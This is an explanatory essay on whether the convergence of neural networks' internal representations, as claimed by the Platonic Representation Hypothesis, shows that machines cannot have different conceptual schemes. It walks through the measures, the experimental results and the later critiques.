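# Does the Convergence of AI Models' Representations Show That Machines Cannot Have Different Conceptual Schemes?

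## What is the argument from convergence against plural machine schemes?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers train the network by feeding it examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights until the errors shrink. Networks differ in their training data, size and internal design, but since the mid-2010s researchers have found that separately trained networks often encode the same items in similar ways. A few studies suggest that this similarity grows as the networks become more capable.

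Based on these findings, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different data, training goals and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In the analogy, the training data are the shadows and the real world casts them. If the hypothesis is right, it seems to bear on an old philosophical dispute over whether there is one correct way to divide up the world or several. Machines that all end up with the same picture of reality would hardly have rival ways of dividing it up. This is the argument from convergence, but it needs further steps to reach its conclusion.

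### What a conceptual scheme is

A conceptual scheme is a system of categories by which a thinker sorts the world and states facts about it. For example, English has one word, "uncle", for a mother's brother and a father's brother. Classical Latin has two, *avunculus* and *patruus*, and no ordinary word that covers both. A Roman and an English speaker could sort the members of the same family differently without either being mistaken.

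In astronomy, for example, Ptolemy and Copernicus disagreed about what a planet is, not only about how many there are. For Ptolemy, in the second century, a planet was a body that wanders against the background of the fixed stars, so the Sun and the Moon were planets, the Earth was not, and there were seven in all. For Copernicus, a planet was a body that circles the Sun, so the Earth joined the list, the Sun and the Moon left it, and the count fell to six. In the extreme case, two theories lack a common vocabulary into which both could be translated without loss. The philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend called such theories incommensurable.

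Scheme relativism is the view that there are, or could be, different conceptual schemes and that none of them is uniquely correct. Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, points out that relativism presupposes alternative schemes but that alternative schemes do not imply relativism. Someone can learn both ways of sorting uncles and conclude nothing about truth. Wang also separates radical relativists, who hold that schemes can differ so far that communication breaks down completely, from modest ones, who expect schemes to overlap in part and communication to fail in part. Both positions require alternative schemes, so an argument that ruled out such schemes would defeat both, which makes the argument from convergence attractive to an opponent of relativism.

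Two machines have different conceptual schemes only if they sort things into different categories. Different answers are not enough, because if one network labels a blurred photograph "husky" and another labels it "wolf", they may have the same two categories and one of them may simply be wrong. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, borrow an example of different categories from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call an object "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before 2050. Call it "bleen" if the colours are the other way round. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. A machine that sorted by grue and bleen would therefore fit all past observations as well as one that sorted by green and blue, but the two would classify emeralds first observed after 2050 differently. The date in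 its definition does not show that "grue" is the artificial category, because someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

Some people think that machines already have something like conceptual schemes of their own. Beatrice M. Fazi, for example, argues that large language models (networks that produce text after training on vast amounts of it) build self-enclosed, coherent "worlds". *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* disputes this, drawing on Donald Davidson, who held that nobody could recognise an untranslatable language as a language. Davidson's objection, if it works, needs no empirical evidence, while the argument from convergence is supposed to reach a similar conclusion by measuring models' representations.

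### What a representation is, and how to compare two

When a network processes an input, its artificial neurons take on numerical values. The list of values at one stage is the network's representation of that input, also called an embedding. In Ramidi and Scharp's simplified example, a language model turns the word "cat" into a list beginning 0.1, −0.4, 0.5. Real lists have thousands of entries. Such a list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow from a fixed point, and two inputs count as similar inside a network when their arrows point in similar directions. In a language model, the arrow for "dog" lies fairly close to the arrows for "pet" and "furry" and further from the one for "molasses".

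Researchers can't compare these lists number by number, because the tenth number in one network has nothing to do with the tenth number in another. Ramidi and Scharp explain that even two training runs on identical data give different arrows, since each run starts from random values. But the runs preserve how each arrow relates to all the others. Researchers therefore build a table for each network, showing how close it places every input to every other input, and compare the tables. Each table is the network's similarity structure, or kernel. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this procedure as "measuring the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*.

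Suppose network A scores the closeness of dog and wolf at 0.9, dog and cat at 0.7, and dog and jellyfish at 0.1, while network B scores the same pairs at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. Both networks place dog far from jellyfish, but A places it closer to wolf and B places it closer to cat. "Alignment" here means how similar two such sets of scores are, not whether a machine serves human values. "Convergence" means a rise in alignment as networks become larger or more capable.

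The most striking comparisons are between networks that take different modalities, or kinds of data, such as text, images, video or sound. A network that takes only images and a network that takes only text have no inputs in common, so Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia together with their captions. They fed the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared the table for the pictures with the table for the captions. Convergence here would be harder to explain away than convergence between similar systems, because two networks with the same training data might grow alike by picking up the quirks of that data. Networks trained on different data are a better test, and networks trained on different kinds of data are better still.

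### The argument in four premises

The argument needs a premise connecting the hypothesis, which is about representations, to the conclusion, which is about conceptual schemes. The following version is a reconstruction from claims that different people have made separately.

1. The representations of neural networks grow more alike as the networks grow larger and more capable, across differences of training data, design and modality.
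2. The best explanation of this growing likeness is the structure of the world.
3. Sharing a similarity structure is the same thing as sharing a conceptual scheme, or at least is enough for it.
4. What holds of today's networks holds of capable learners in general.

Therefore there are no plural machine schemes: capable machines will not end up with different ones.

Premise 1 makes two empirical claims, that there is alignment and that it is rising. Ramidi and Scharp accept that different networks share some structure. They also grant that there is considerable evidence of a rise, but their own argument does not depend on it. The argument from convergence needs both claims. A fixed degree of similarity would give no reason to expect the remaining differences to disappear, and a rise from a very low level might stop well short of sameness. Huh and colleagues say that the networks they studied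 arrive at similar but not identical representations. The next section describes the measures and the results of 2024, and the section on stricter measurement examines how much of the rise is real.

Premise 2 is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on the rival explanations it beats. Huh and colleagues distinguish convergence itself from what premise 2 infers from it. Earlier work had described an "Anna Karenina scenario", named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, in which all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way. The Platonic hypothesis adds that this shared representation reflects the reality behind the data, which one could reject while accepting the scenario.

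Ramidi and Scharp argue that different modalities share a structure because people made all the texts, photographs and recordings, and the patterns in those records come from patterns in how people experience the world. They point out that the word for "dragon" occupies almost the same position among its neighbours in English and Portuguese, near "serpent" and "monster", although there are no dragons. The example shows that a shared structure can come from what people write and draw just as well as from what exists. It does not refute premise 2, because a defender can reply that the world contains many stories about dragons. If human experience is the better explanation, the argument from convergence supports only the much weaker conclusion that machines trained on human records inherit roughly human ways of sorting things. The sections on why models might converge, shared training data,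 shared architecture and training method, and models that are not independent of one another all bear on premise 2.

Experiments on alignment could not establish premise 3 by themselves. The case for it starts from the idea that a concept is defined by its relations to other concepts. The linguist John Rupert Firth wrote that one knows a word "by the company it keeps", and Ramidi and Scharp likewise hold that the information in an embedding is entirely relational. If that is right, two networks with the same table of similarities have the same concepts.

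Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that a table of similarities does not determine what the items in it represent. They borrow a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when a dog is present, and also when a horse is present in poor light. The pattern of occurrence alone does not determine whether the state represents dogs, so that the horse case is a mistake, or dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, so that there is no mistake. Two systems could have perfectly matching patterns, and the question would remain open for both. A simpler objection is that a table of similarities records distances but not the boundaries that a scheme of categories also needs. Two people with the same map can draw the borders in different places. The section on whether a shared similarity structure amounts to a shared scheme discusses this objection.

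Premise 4 extends the argument from existing machines to possible ones. The argument needs this step because scheme relativists claim only that there could be different schemes, and no survey of current networks can show that there could not. Premise 4 depends heavily on premise 2. There is some reason to expect learners nobody has built yet to converge too if the world itself pushes learners towards one representation, but very little if the push comes from internet text and a few popular designs.

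Huh and colleagues make a narrower claim, limited to systems that perform well on many tasks. They allow that a special-purpose system might do best with a representation "detached from reality". They also suggest that AI researchers may be steering their systems towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Ramidi and Scharp imagine an intelligence from another planet, with other senses and another environment, and leave open whether its representations would line up with ours. The section on models that are not independent covers how far today's networks can stand in for learners in general. The section on relativism covers which relativists would have to concede if the networks could do so, and the last section assesses the four premises together.

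### Who draws the conclusion

The main text of the MIT group's paper does not discuss conceptual schemes. It does say that the hypothesis is related to "convergent realism", the view in the philosophy of science that science is converging on truth, and Landau and Keren emphasize this connection. They allow that the hypothesis can be read modestly, as the claim that different models may come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their data, which leaves the nature of reality open. But they think the appeal to convergent realism makes it hard to avoid a stronger reading, on which the models are recovering the structure of reality itself. The MIT paper gives some support to both readings. It refers to the actual world outside Plato's cave, but in its mathematics the "events" that make up the world can be mere labels for observations, with no further physical meaning.

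The blogger SE Gyges comes closest to stating the argument outright, in the essay *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Gyges claims that any information-processing system will converge on "one and only one shared way of representing things" as it takes in more information about more things, and says that the MIT authors stop short of this claim. Because there is one world, Gyges adds, "there is only one true map". The essay does not talk about conceptual schemes, but it states premises 2 and 4 and the conclusion about as strongly as possible.

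Part of Gyges's evidence is a method that translates one text model's embeddings into another's without learning from matched examples. Gyges infers from its success that there is only one accurate way to represent the meaning of text. This goes well beyond the evidence, which shows that two particular models have enough in common for translation to work. The same is true of Latin and English, even though Latin has separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother. Gyges also concedes that every real system has only a partial map, because its data and resources are finite. A modest relativist could accept that and ask why two machines with different partial maps should not count as having different schemes.

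*All AI Models Might Be The Same* (Morris 2025) is more tentative but just as ambitious. Morris suggests that if AI models do learn a universal language, people might be able to use it to talk to whales.

Phillip Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, told Quanta Magazine in January 2026 that half the research community calls the hypothesis obvious and the other half calls it "obviously wrong". Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the paper's four authors, is in the second half and thinks the differences between models are more instructive to study. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for the tendency of larger models to produce more accidental matches. Much of the reported alignment then disappeared, and what remained was mostly similarity among near neighbours. *What Converges in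 the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports similarity on a larger scale as well, but this weakens substantially as the test requires closer agreement about exact distances.

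## How is likeness between models measured, and what did the 2024 study find?

To measure how alike two networks are, researchers must choose how to fill in each network's similarity table and how to compare the two tables. Both choices affect the result. Huh and colleagues tried several ways of comparing tables, and the rise in alignment they report is much clearer with some than with others.

Each entry in a table is an inner product. Write f(xᵢ) for the vector that a network assigns to input number i. The kernel is then

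K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

where the dot means that one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have the inner product 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Both have length 1, and for vectors of length 1 the inner product is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Rotating every vector by the same angle changes the entries but not the inner products. A quarter turn takes these two vectors to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and their inner product is still 0.6. Two networks can therefore have the same kernel even if all their vectors differ.

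The same formula can compare a vision model's table for pictures with a language model's table for their captions. If picture 3 goes with caption 3 and picture 8 with caption 8, the entry for 3 and 8 in one table corresponds to the entry for 3 and 8 in the other. The comparison uses no other link between the two networks.

### Neighbour overlap

The main measure in the 2024 paper depends only on which inputs lie closest together. For each input i, find the k inputs most similar to it in model A and call that set A(i). Do the same in model B to get B(i). The score for input i is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

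m(i) = |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

The top of the fraction is the number of inputs on both lists. Neighbour overlap, or mKNN (for mutual k-nearest neighbours), is the average of m(i) over all the inputs. A score of 1 means the two models' lists match for every input, and 0 means they never share a neighbour.

Suppose there are six captioned photographs and k = 2. Suppose also that the vision model places pictures containing sea and sky close together, while the language model places captions about animals close together.

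| Photograph | Two nearest in the vision model | Two nearest in the language model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | sailing boat, lighthouse | dog on a sofa, cat on a sofa | 0 |
| Dog on a sofa | cat on a sofa, dog on a beach | dog on a beach, cat on a sofa | 1 |
| Cat on a sofa | dog on a sofa, dog on a beach | dog on a sofa, dog on a beach | 1 |
| Sailing boat | lighthouse, dog on a beach | harbour, lighthouse | 0.5 |
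| Lighthouse | sailing boat, dog on a beach | sailing boat, harbour | 0.5 |
| Harbour | sailing boat, lighthouse | sailing boat, lighthouse | 1 |

The scores add up to 4, and dividing by six photographs gives a neighbour overlap of 0.67. Two unrelated models would also agree quite often in so small a set. Each photograph has five possible neighbours, two of which are on the vision model's list, so a neighbour picked at random for the language model would be on that list two times in five. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves the general formula for chance agreement, k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours listed for each input and n is the number of inputs. Here it gives 2/5 = 0.4.

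With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, chance agreement is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01. A score of 0.4 would be far above chance here but would show no likeness beyond chance in the toy example, so a neighbour overlap score means little without n and k. If k were 5 in the toy example, any two models would score 1, because every list would contain all the other photographs.

Neighbour overlap stays the same if one rotates all of a model's vectors together or multiplies them all by the same number. It also stays the same if the distances change but the lists of neighbours do not. The order of the neighbours makes no difference either, so the dog on the sofa scores 1 although its two lists run in opposite orders. Items beyond the k-th neighbour do not affect the score.

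### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every entry in both tables. One first centres each table by subtracting from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then adding back the average of the whole table. Otherwise two networks could look alike merely because both rate everything as fairly similar to everything else. Write K̃ and L̃ for the centred tables of the two models. Then

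HSIC(K, L) = (1 / (n − 1)²) × Σᵢⱼ K̃(i, j) L̃(i, j)

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are related. The sum is large when the same pairs of inputs get high entries in both tables. Dividing by the square root puts the score between 0 and 1 and cancels any difference in overall scale. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA more simply as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, with each treated as a single long vector.

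CKA does not change under rotation or uniform scaling, but it does change when some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues chose this property deliberately when they proposed CKA for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They proved that a measure unaffected by every reversible linear transformation, including uneven stretching, gives the same score to any two networks whose vectors have at least as many entries as there are inputs. Such a measure would be useless for the comparison of pictures and captions, which uses 1,024 inputs, because the vectors in many language models have several thousand entries.

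Kornblith and colleagues also tested whether CKA could find corresponding layers in image networks with the same design but different random starting weights. A layer is one stage of a network's processing, and each layer has its own vectors. CKA identified the matching layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the next best measure, which was based on linear regression.

CKA and neighbour overlap can give very different results. Suppose two models each place six photographs along a line, two of dogs, two of boats and two of trains. In model A the dogs are around −4, the boats around −2 and the trains around 6. In model B the dogs are again around −4, but the trains are around −2 and the boats around 6. In both models, each photograph's nearest neighbour is the other photograph of the same kind, so neighbour overlap with k = 1 is 1, the maximum. CKA is only about 0.02, because the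 dogs are close to the boats in model A but to the trains in model B. Conversely, if two models have the same tight groups in the same places but arrange the photographs within each group differently, CKA will be close to 1 while neighbour overlap may be low.

Huh and colleagues began with CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models that take the same kind of data. They then chose neighbour overlap, arguing that CKA is too strict for their purpose because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. They also tried a hybrid that applies CKA only to near neighbours, and the trend became clearer as they shrank the neighbourhood.

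Their reason is sensible for comparisons like the one between oranges and Bill Gates. But a measure limited to ten neighbours also leaves out relations that matter more, such as whether dogs as a group are closer to people or to furniture. They also chose this measure after CKA had given a disappointing result, so the main finding is evidence about local likeness rather than whole similarity structures.

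### The comparison of 78 vision models

Huh and colleagues first reviewed earlier signs of convergence. In 2015, for example, Lenc and Vedaldi had shown that a learned map could join the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another without ruining performance. Other researchers had paired an encoder trained in English with a decoder trained in French. Kornblith and colleagues had found that wider image networks were more alike, and that networks trained on two different image collections were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones.

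Huh and colleagues then asked whether better vision models are more alike. They collected 78 models, which differed in design, training goal and training data. Seventeen were vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. One was an untrained network with random weights. The other sixty were ResNets, an older design. These were trained by contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same image and different vectors to different images.

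The 2024 study measured competence by testing all 78 models on the 19 image-classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. It kept each network's weights fixed and fitted a simple classifier to its vectors, so the results reflect how useful the representation already was. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best score any of the 78 achieved on it. The study grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and measured neighbour overlap within each group, using k = 10 and 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a dataset of scenes.

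The vision models that solved more tasks were more alike than the weak ones, which differed from one another in many ways. Most alternative measures ranked the pairs of models in much the same order, so this result depends less on the choice of measure than the comparison of images with text does.

However, the models also differed in their training data, since some of the ResNets had learned from synthetic images instead of photographs. That training might both lower a network's test scores and make its representation unusual, without either causing the other. The experiment therefore shows that competence and likeness are correlated among these models, but not that competence causes likeness.

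### Pictures against captions

The comparison across modalities used 1,024 of the Wikipedia pairs, again with k = 10. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of various sizes, trained in several ways.

A language model produces a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the 2024 study averaged these to get one vector per caption. Using only the last token did not give strong alignment. Nobody knew in advance which layers would match, so the study compared every layer of the language model with every layer of the vision model and reported the highest score. Choosing the maximum raises the result somewhat, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for, among other effects.

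The 2024 study scored each language model by how well it predicts text. The score is 1 minus the model's bits per byte, so a higher score means better prediction. Bits per byte is roughly how much information the model lacks, on average, about each character of text. Alignment with vision models rose roughly in a straight line with this score, and better vision models also aligned more closely with language models. But alignment reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

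The CLIP models, trained to match images with their captions, aligned with language models more closely than vision models trained on images alone did. This is unsurprising, because text had already shaped their representations. CLIP's alignment fell after further training to sort images into fixed categories, so training can also move a network away from the shared structure. This is consistent with the Platonic hypothesis, which does not require specialized models to converge.

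Image and text models can agree a fair amount without being trained together. In *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly*, Maniparambil (2024) compared image and text networks on COCO, a set of photographs with captions written by people. Some pairs that had never trained together had CKA scores comparable to those of CLIP's image and text halves, which were trained jointly. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found something similar with neighbour overlap. Their best separately trained pairs scored above 0.3 on COCO and on DOCCI, a set with long, detailed captions, and beat both CLIP and SigLIP 2, another jointly trained system. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer jointly trained system, scored higher than any of them.

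### Captions and test scores

The score may be low because a caption contains much less information than its picture. A caption that gives only a building's name, for example, leaves out the grey sky and the passing bus. Huh and colleagues tested this explanation by having a language model summarise detailed image captions at several shorter lengths. Longer captions gave higher alignment.

They suggest on this basis that two representations can align only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. On that view, better captions would raise the score even if the models stayed the same. Herbst and colleagues also found that shortening the DOCCI captions lowered alignment but left the ranking of the model pairs largely unchanged. Caption quality can therefore explain some, but not all, of the gap between 0.16 and 1. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*,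 found that with other measures the gain from longer captions levels off at 100 to 250 words, when language and vision models are still much less alike than two vision models are.

If models converge on an accurate picture of reality, the more aligned ones should do better on practical tests. Huh and colleagues checked this by comparing language models' alignment with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, to their scores on two benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, scores rose steadily with alignment. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, scores stayed low over much of the alignment range and then climbed sharply.

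Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so size could explain both the higher scores and the higher alignment. The mathematics result also looks weaker in later work. Herbst and colleagues tested 21 language models using the DOCCI captions and found a strong correlation (0.73) between alignment and scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, but no significant correlation with scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. They suggest that answering science questions draws on knowledge about the world that images also contain, whereas mathematical reasoning depends less on it. If so, alignment reflects this kind of knowledge rather than general competence.

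### How much is 0.16?

Huh and colleagues themselves ask whether a score of 0.16 means strong alignment, with noise making up the rest, or poor alignment, with major differences still to explain. They leave the question open.

A score of 0.16 with k = 10 means that a picture and its caption share, on average, 1.6 of their ten neighbours. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours, so the networks are clearly related. The relation is not close, though, since on average more than eight of the ten neighbours differ.

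Koepke and colleagues repeated the 2024 set-up with one language model and the vision model DINOv2 and got a score of 0.135. Herbst and colleagues used the same Wikipedia pairs with newer models, and their highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.143. Their highest score between two vision models was 0.538, and two language models reached about 0.5. So their highest score between a language model and a vision model was a little more than a quarter of the highest score between two models of the same modality.

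The gap is hard to attribute to noise in the measure, because the same measure gives much higher scores when both models take the same kind of input. Poor captions account for part of the gap, but scores on better captions are still just over 0.3, well below 0.5. The structure the networks share is real but limited. Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 dimensions were enough to capture most of the agreement between language and vision, although the language models' vectors had between 1,536 and 5,120.

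A score of 1 would also be a strange target. If two vision models share only about half of their ten nearest neighbours, a language model could become as similar to a vision model as another vision model is, and the two would still share only about half of their neighbours.

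## Why might different models converge, and on what?

Premise 2 of the argument from convergence says that the structure of the world best explains the similarity between networks. Huh and colleagues support this by describing three pressures that could push networks towards a common representation, then proving what that representation would be for an idealised kind of learner. The pressures could have this effect even if the common representation had little to do with reality, so premise 2 depends mainly on the proof.

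### Three pressures

According to the multitask scaling hypothesis, models converge as they learn to do more tasks, because each task rules out some representations. Fewer representations are good enough for a hundred tasks than for ten. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on average brightness, but brightness won't help it to recognise animals or read street signs. The hypothesis applies to language models because predicting the next word of any text involves many different tasks. Huh and colleagues add that as the training data grow, doing well on the data comes closer to doing well on the world that produced them.

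The argument is weakest where it infers that solutions are more similar because there are fewer of them. The equation x² = 4 has only two solutions, 2 and −2, and they are not close together. Tasks also constrain a network's outputs, but the argument is about its internal representations. For example, the green–blue machine and the grue–bleen machine would pass all the same colour tests until 2050.

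According to the capacity hypothesis, larger networks are more likely to converge than smaller ones. If one representation is best for a given training objective, two small networks may be unable to express it and may end up with different approximations. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best representation, even if their designs differ.

This reasoning assumes that there is a single best representation, but there may be many. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, studied a network simple enough to solve exactly, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a table of numbers. If one layer also multiplies the first entry of every vector by ten and the next layer divides it by ten, the network's output and accuracy stay the same, but the vectors between the two layers have different inner products.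 Any reversible transformation would work in place of this scaling, so there are infinitely many equally good solutions, and almost none of them match one another.

Ziyin and Chuang nevertheless prove that these networks converge under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting the weights after each small random batch of examples. The randomness has the same effect as a slight extra penalty on large adjustments, and only the matching solutions minimise that penalty. Two such networks end up with the same representation, up to rotation and scaling, even if they have different numbers of layers and receive the data in different forms. This seems to support the Platonic hypothesis, but the cause is none of the three that Huh and colleagues proposed. The rival solutions all compute the same function with the same capacity, and SGD selects among them.

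According to the simplicity bias hypothesis, deep networks tend towards simple fits to the data, and larger networks do so more strongly. Huh and colleagues use this to answer a worry about the capacity hypothesis, that larger networks might diverge because they have more ways of fitting the same data. Part of the bias comes from deliberate measures such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, and part appears without any such measure.

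What counts as simple, however, depends on the vocabulary one starts with, as the case of "grue" shows. A network's design plays a similar role, since it makes some functions easier to express than others. Two networks might therefore find the same solution simple because engineers built them alike. Simplicity also does not guarantee that representations will match. In Ziyin and Chuang's model, they stop matching when weight decay is used without the randomness of SGD, because the vectors between the layers then depend on the form of the input data. This is one very simple model, and the result may not carry over to large networks, but it shows that weight decay, a standard source of simplicity, can make representations differ.

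### What an idealised learner learns

The three pressures do not specify what models converge on. Huh and colleagues describe this end point by imagining a world made up of a sequence of separate events. Each modality records these events in its own way, such as in photographs, sounds or words. Their proof assumes that every recording is one-to-one, so the same event always gives the same observation and different events give different observations.

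A contrastive learner in this world receives pairs of observations. The observations in a positive pair occurred within a fixed time window of each other, while those in a negative pair are combined at random. The learner scores each pair by the inner product of the two observations' vectors, and training adjusts the vectors until the scores separate positive pairs from negative ones as well as possible.

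Write P(a, b) for the probability that a positive pair consists of a and b, and P(a) and P(b) for how common each observation is by itself. A random pair consists of a and b with probability P(a)P(b). If half of all pairs are positive, the odds that a pair of a and b is positive are P(a, b) divided by P(a)P(b). The best possible score is the logarithm of the odds, so a perfectly trained learner has

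f(a) · f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

The number c depends on the share of pairs that are positive, and is 0 if that share is half. The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of a and b. It is 0 if a and b occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if they occur together more often, and negative if less often.

Suppose one learner sees photographs and another sees words, and each kind of photograph corresponds to exactly one word. Replacing photographs with words doesn't change how often the events occur together. The two learners' data therefore have the same PMI values, and both learn the same similarity structure, apart from the constant, although neither has seen the other's data.

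### Rain, umbrellas and sun

A simple example is a world with three kinds of event: rain, umbrella and sun. Each entry below gives the probability that a positive pair is the row's event followed by the column's event.

| | Rain | Umbrella | Sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Umbrella | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Sun | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The totals give how common each event is. Using natural logarithms:

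- Rain and umbrella: log[0.15 / (0.30 × 0.30)] = log 1.67 = 0.51
- Rain and rain: log[0.10 / (0.30 × 0.30)] = log 1.11 = 0.11
- Rain and sun: log[0.05 / (0.30 × 0.40)] = log 0.42 = −0.88

Rain occurs with umbrellas more often than chance would predict and with sun much less often. A model trained on photographs and a model trained on words would both learn this, provided every rain photograph corresponded to the word "rain" and every umbrella photograph to the word "umbrella".

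With these numbers, however, the learner could only approximate the table. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of each vector's inner product with itself, minus twice their inner product with each other. For rain and umbrella that is 0.11 + 0.11 − 2 × 0.51, or about −0.8, but a squared distance can't be negative. Adding a constant to every entry doesn't help, because the constant cancels out. Huh and colleagues prove that exact vectors exist if the world is "smooth enough", which requires, among other things, that each event recurs near itself often enough. Swapping the 0.10s and 0.15s in the table makes an exact solution possible and leaves the value for rain and sun at −0.88.

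The one-to-one assumption matters more. Suppose the captions describe both rain and umbrellas as "wet weather". Wet weather then has a total probability of 0.60 and co-occurs with sun with probability 0.10 in each order. Its PMI with sun is log[0.10 / (0.60 × 0.40)], which is again −0.88. The caption model still places wet weather far from sun, so it keeps the coarse structure, but it loses the finer distinction between rain and umbrella, for which the photograph model has separate entries. The PMI is unchanged because rain and umbrellas had the same PMI with sun. If they had differed, the new value would lie between the two.

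The caption model here lacks a distinction that the photograph model draws, just as English has one word, "uncle", where Latin has separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother. Neither model is mistaken. The one-to-one assumption therefore rules out from the start one of the most obvious ways in which conceptual schemes can differ.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof strictly holds only for recordings that lose nothing. They ask whether language can convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that shared information caps alignment, but leave open whether the cap matters in practice. They had a reason to think it might not, since CLIP does well on purely visual tasks even though its training keeps only what images and captions share. Koepke and colleagues conclude from their results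 with longer captions that the cap does matter, and the shortfall they found affects coarse structure as well as fine. If captions only blurred fine distinctions, as in the example, the coarse structure should have survived.

### What the proof establishes

The result shows that idealised contrastive learners converge on the co-occurrence statistics of their data, but not that those statistics capture reality, because it assumes that the data recode the world without losing information. Someone who doubts that photographs and captions do this can still accept the mathematics. *Reality and Practice*, which offers a reading based on Wittgenstein's later work, also treats the Platonic reality as an addition to the mathematics. The statistics also depend on what people chose to photograph and write about.

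Another choice is the length of the window. Rain and sun rarely occur within the same second, but often within the same week. A learner with a window of a second and a learner with a window of a week would therefore acquire different similarity structures from the same events. The proof uses one window for all modalities and gives no reason to think the world determines its length. Each structure correctly records how often things occur together on its own timescale, so neither is false, but the world alone does not settle which one a learner acquires.

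The proof also applies only to perfectly trained learners with enough data, and only to one family of training methods. Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that networks that predict missing or upcoming items learn similar relations. They present their own account as only one candidate for what the Platonic representation might be.

Their exception for special-purpose systems covers cases such as one system that predicts protein structure and another that keeps a car in its lane, since the two tasks may have little in common. They expect the exception to matter more if limits on energy and computing power make specialised shortcuts attractive. The exception weakens premise 4, which is about capable learners in general, because a system can be extremely capable in one domain without being a general-purpose system.

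Huh and colleagues had not seen the same convergence everywhere, even among general systems. Robotics had no standard way of representing the state of the world, partly because robots are slow and expensive and so produce little data. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) still calls the hypothesis "largely unexplored" for systems that predict the results of actions.

### The colour study

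Huh and colleagues checked their account against real data on colour. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The pixels in each pair were at most four pixels apart. They calculated the PMI of each pair of colours and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that those with a high PMI lay close together.

For language, the study put 20 colour words into short sentences such as "This color is red". Two text models, one trained by a contrastive method and the other by predicting missing words, turned the sentences into vectors. For each model, the study arranged the colour words by the distances between their vectors, as it had done with the pixels. It then compared all three arrangements with CIELAB, a colour space in which equal numerical steps are meant to look equal to the human eye.

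The arrangements from photographs and from text roughly matched each other and CIELAB. Neither text model had learned from images, so text alone must contain a good deal of information about how colours look. Abdou and colleagues had found the same for language models in 2021, and saw signs that larger models match better.

Colour is an unusually favourable case, though. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface and have nearly the same colour, so co-occurrence within four pixels is close to a measure of colour similarity. The words "justice" and "law" have no comparable link to nearby pixels. The study also rotated, shifted, rescaled and, if necessary, reflected each arrangement to fit CIELAB as closely as possible before comparing the two. This is a legitimate way to compare shapes, but with only 20 words it leaves a fairly small test.

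### Later theories of the shared object

Two years after the original paper, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, write that there is still no consensus on what the representations converge to. Some theories start from a common source. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), for example, states the hypothesis as the assumption that a single hidden space generates the observations in every modality. This makes the hypothesis precise but assumes the common reality that premise 2 has to support. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, instead study how the similarity of two networks' kernels relates to whether parts of the networks can be joined. They call their results a first step.

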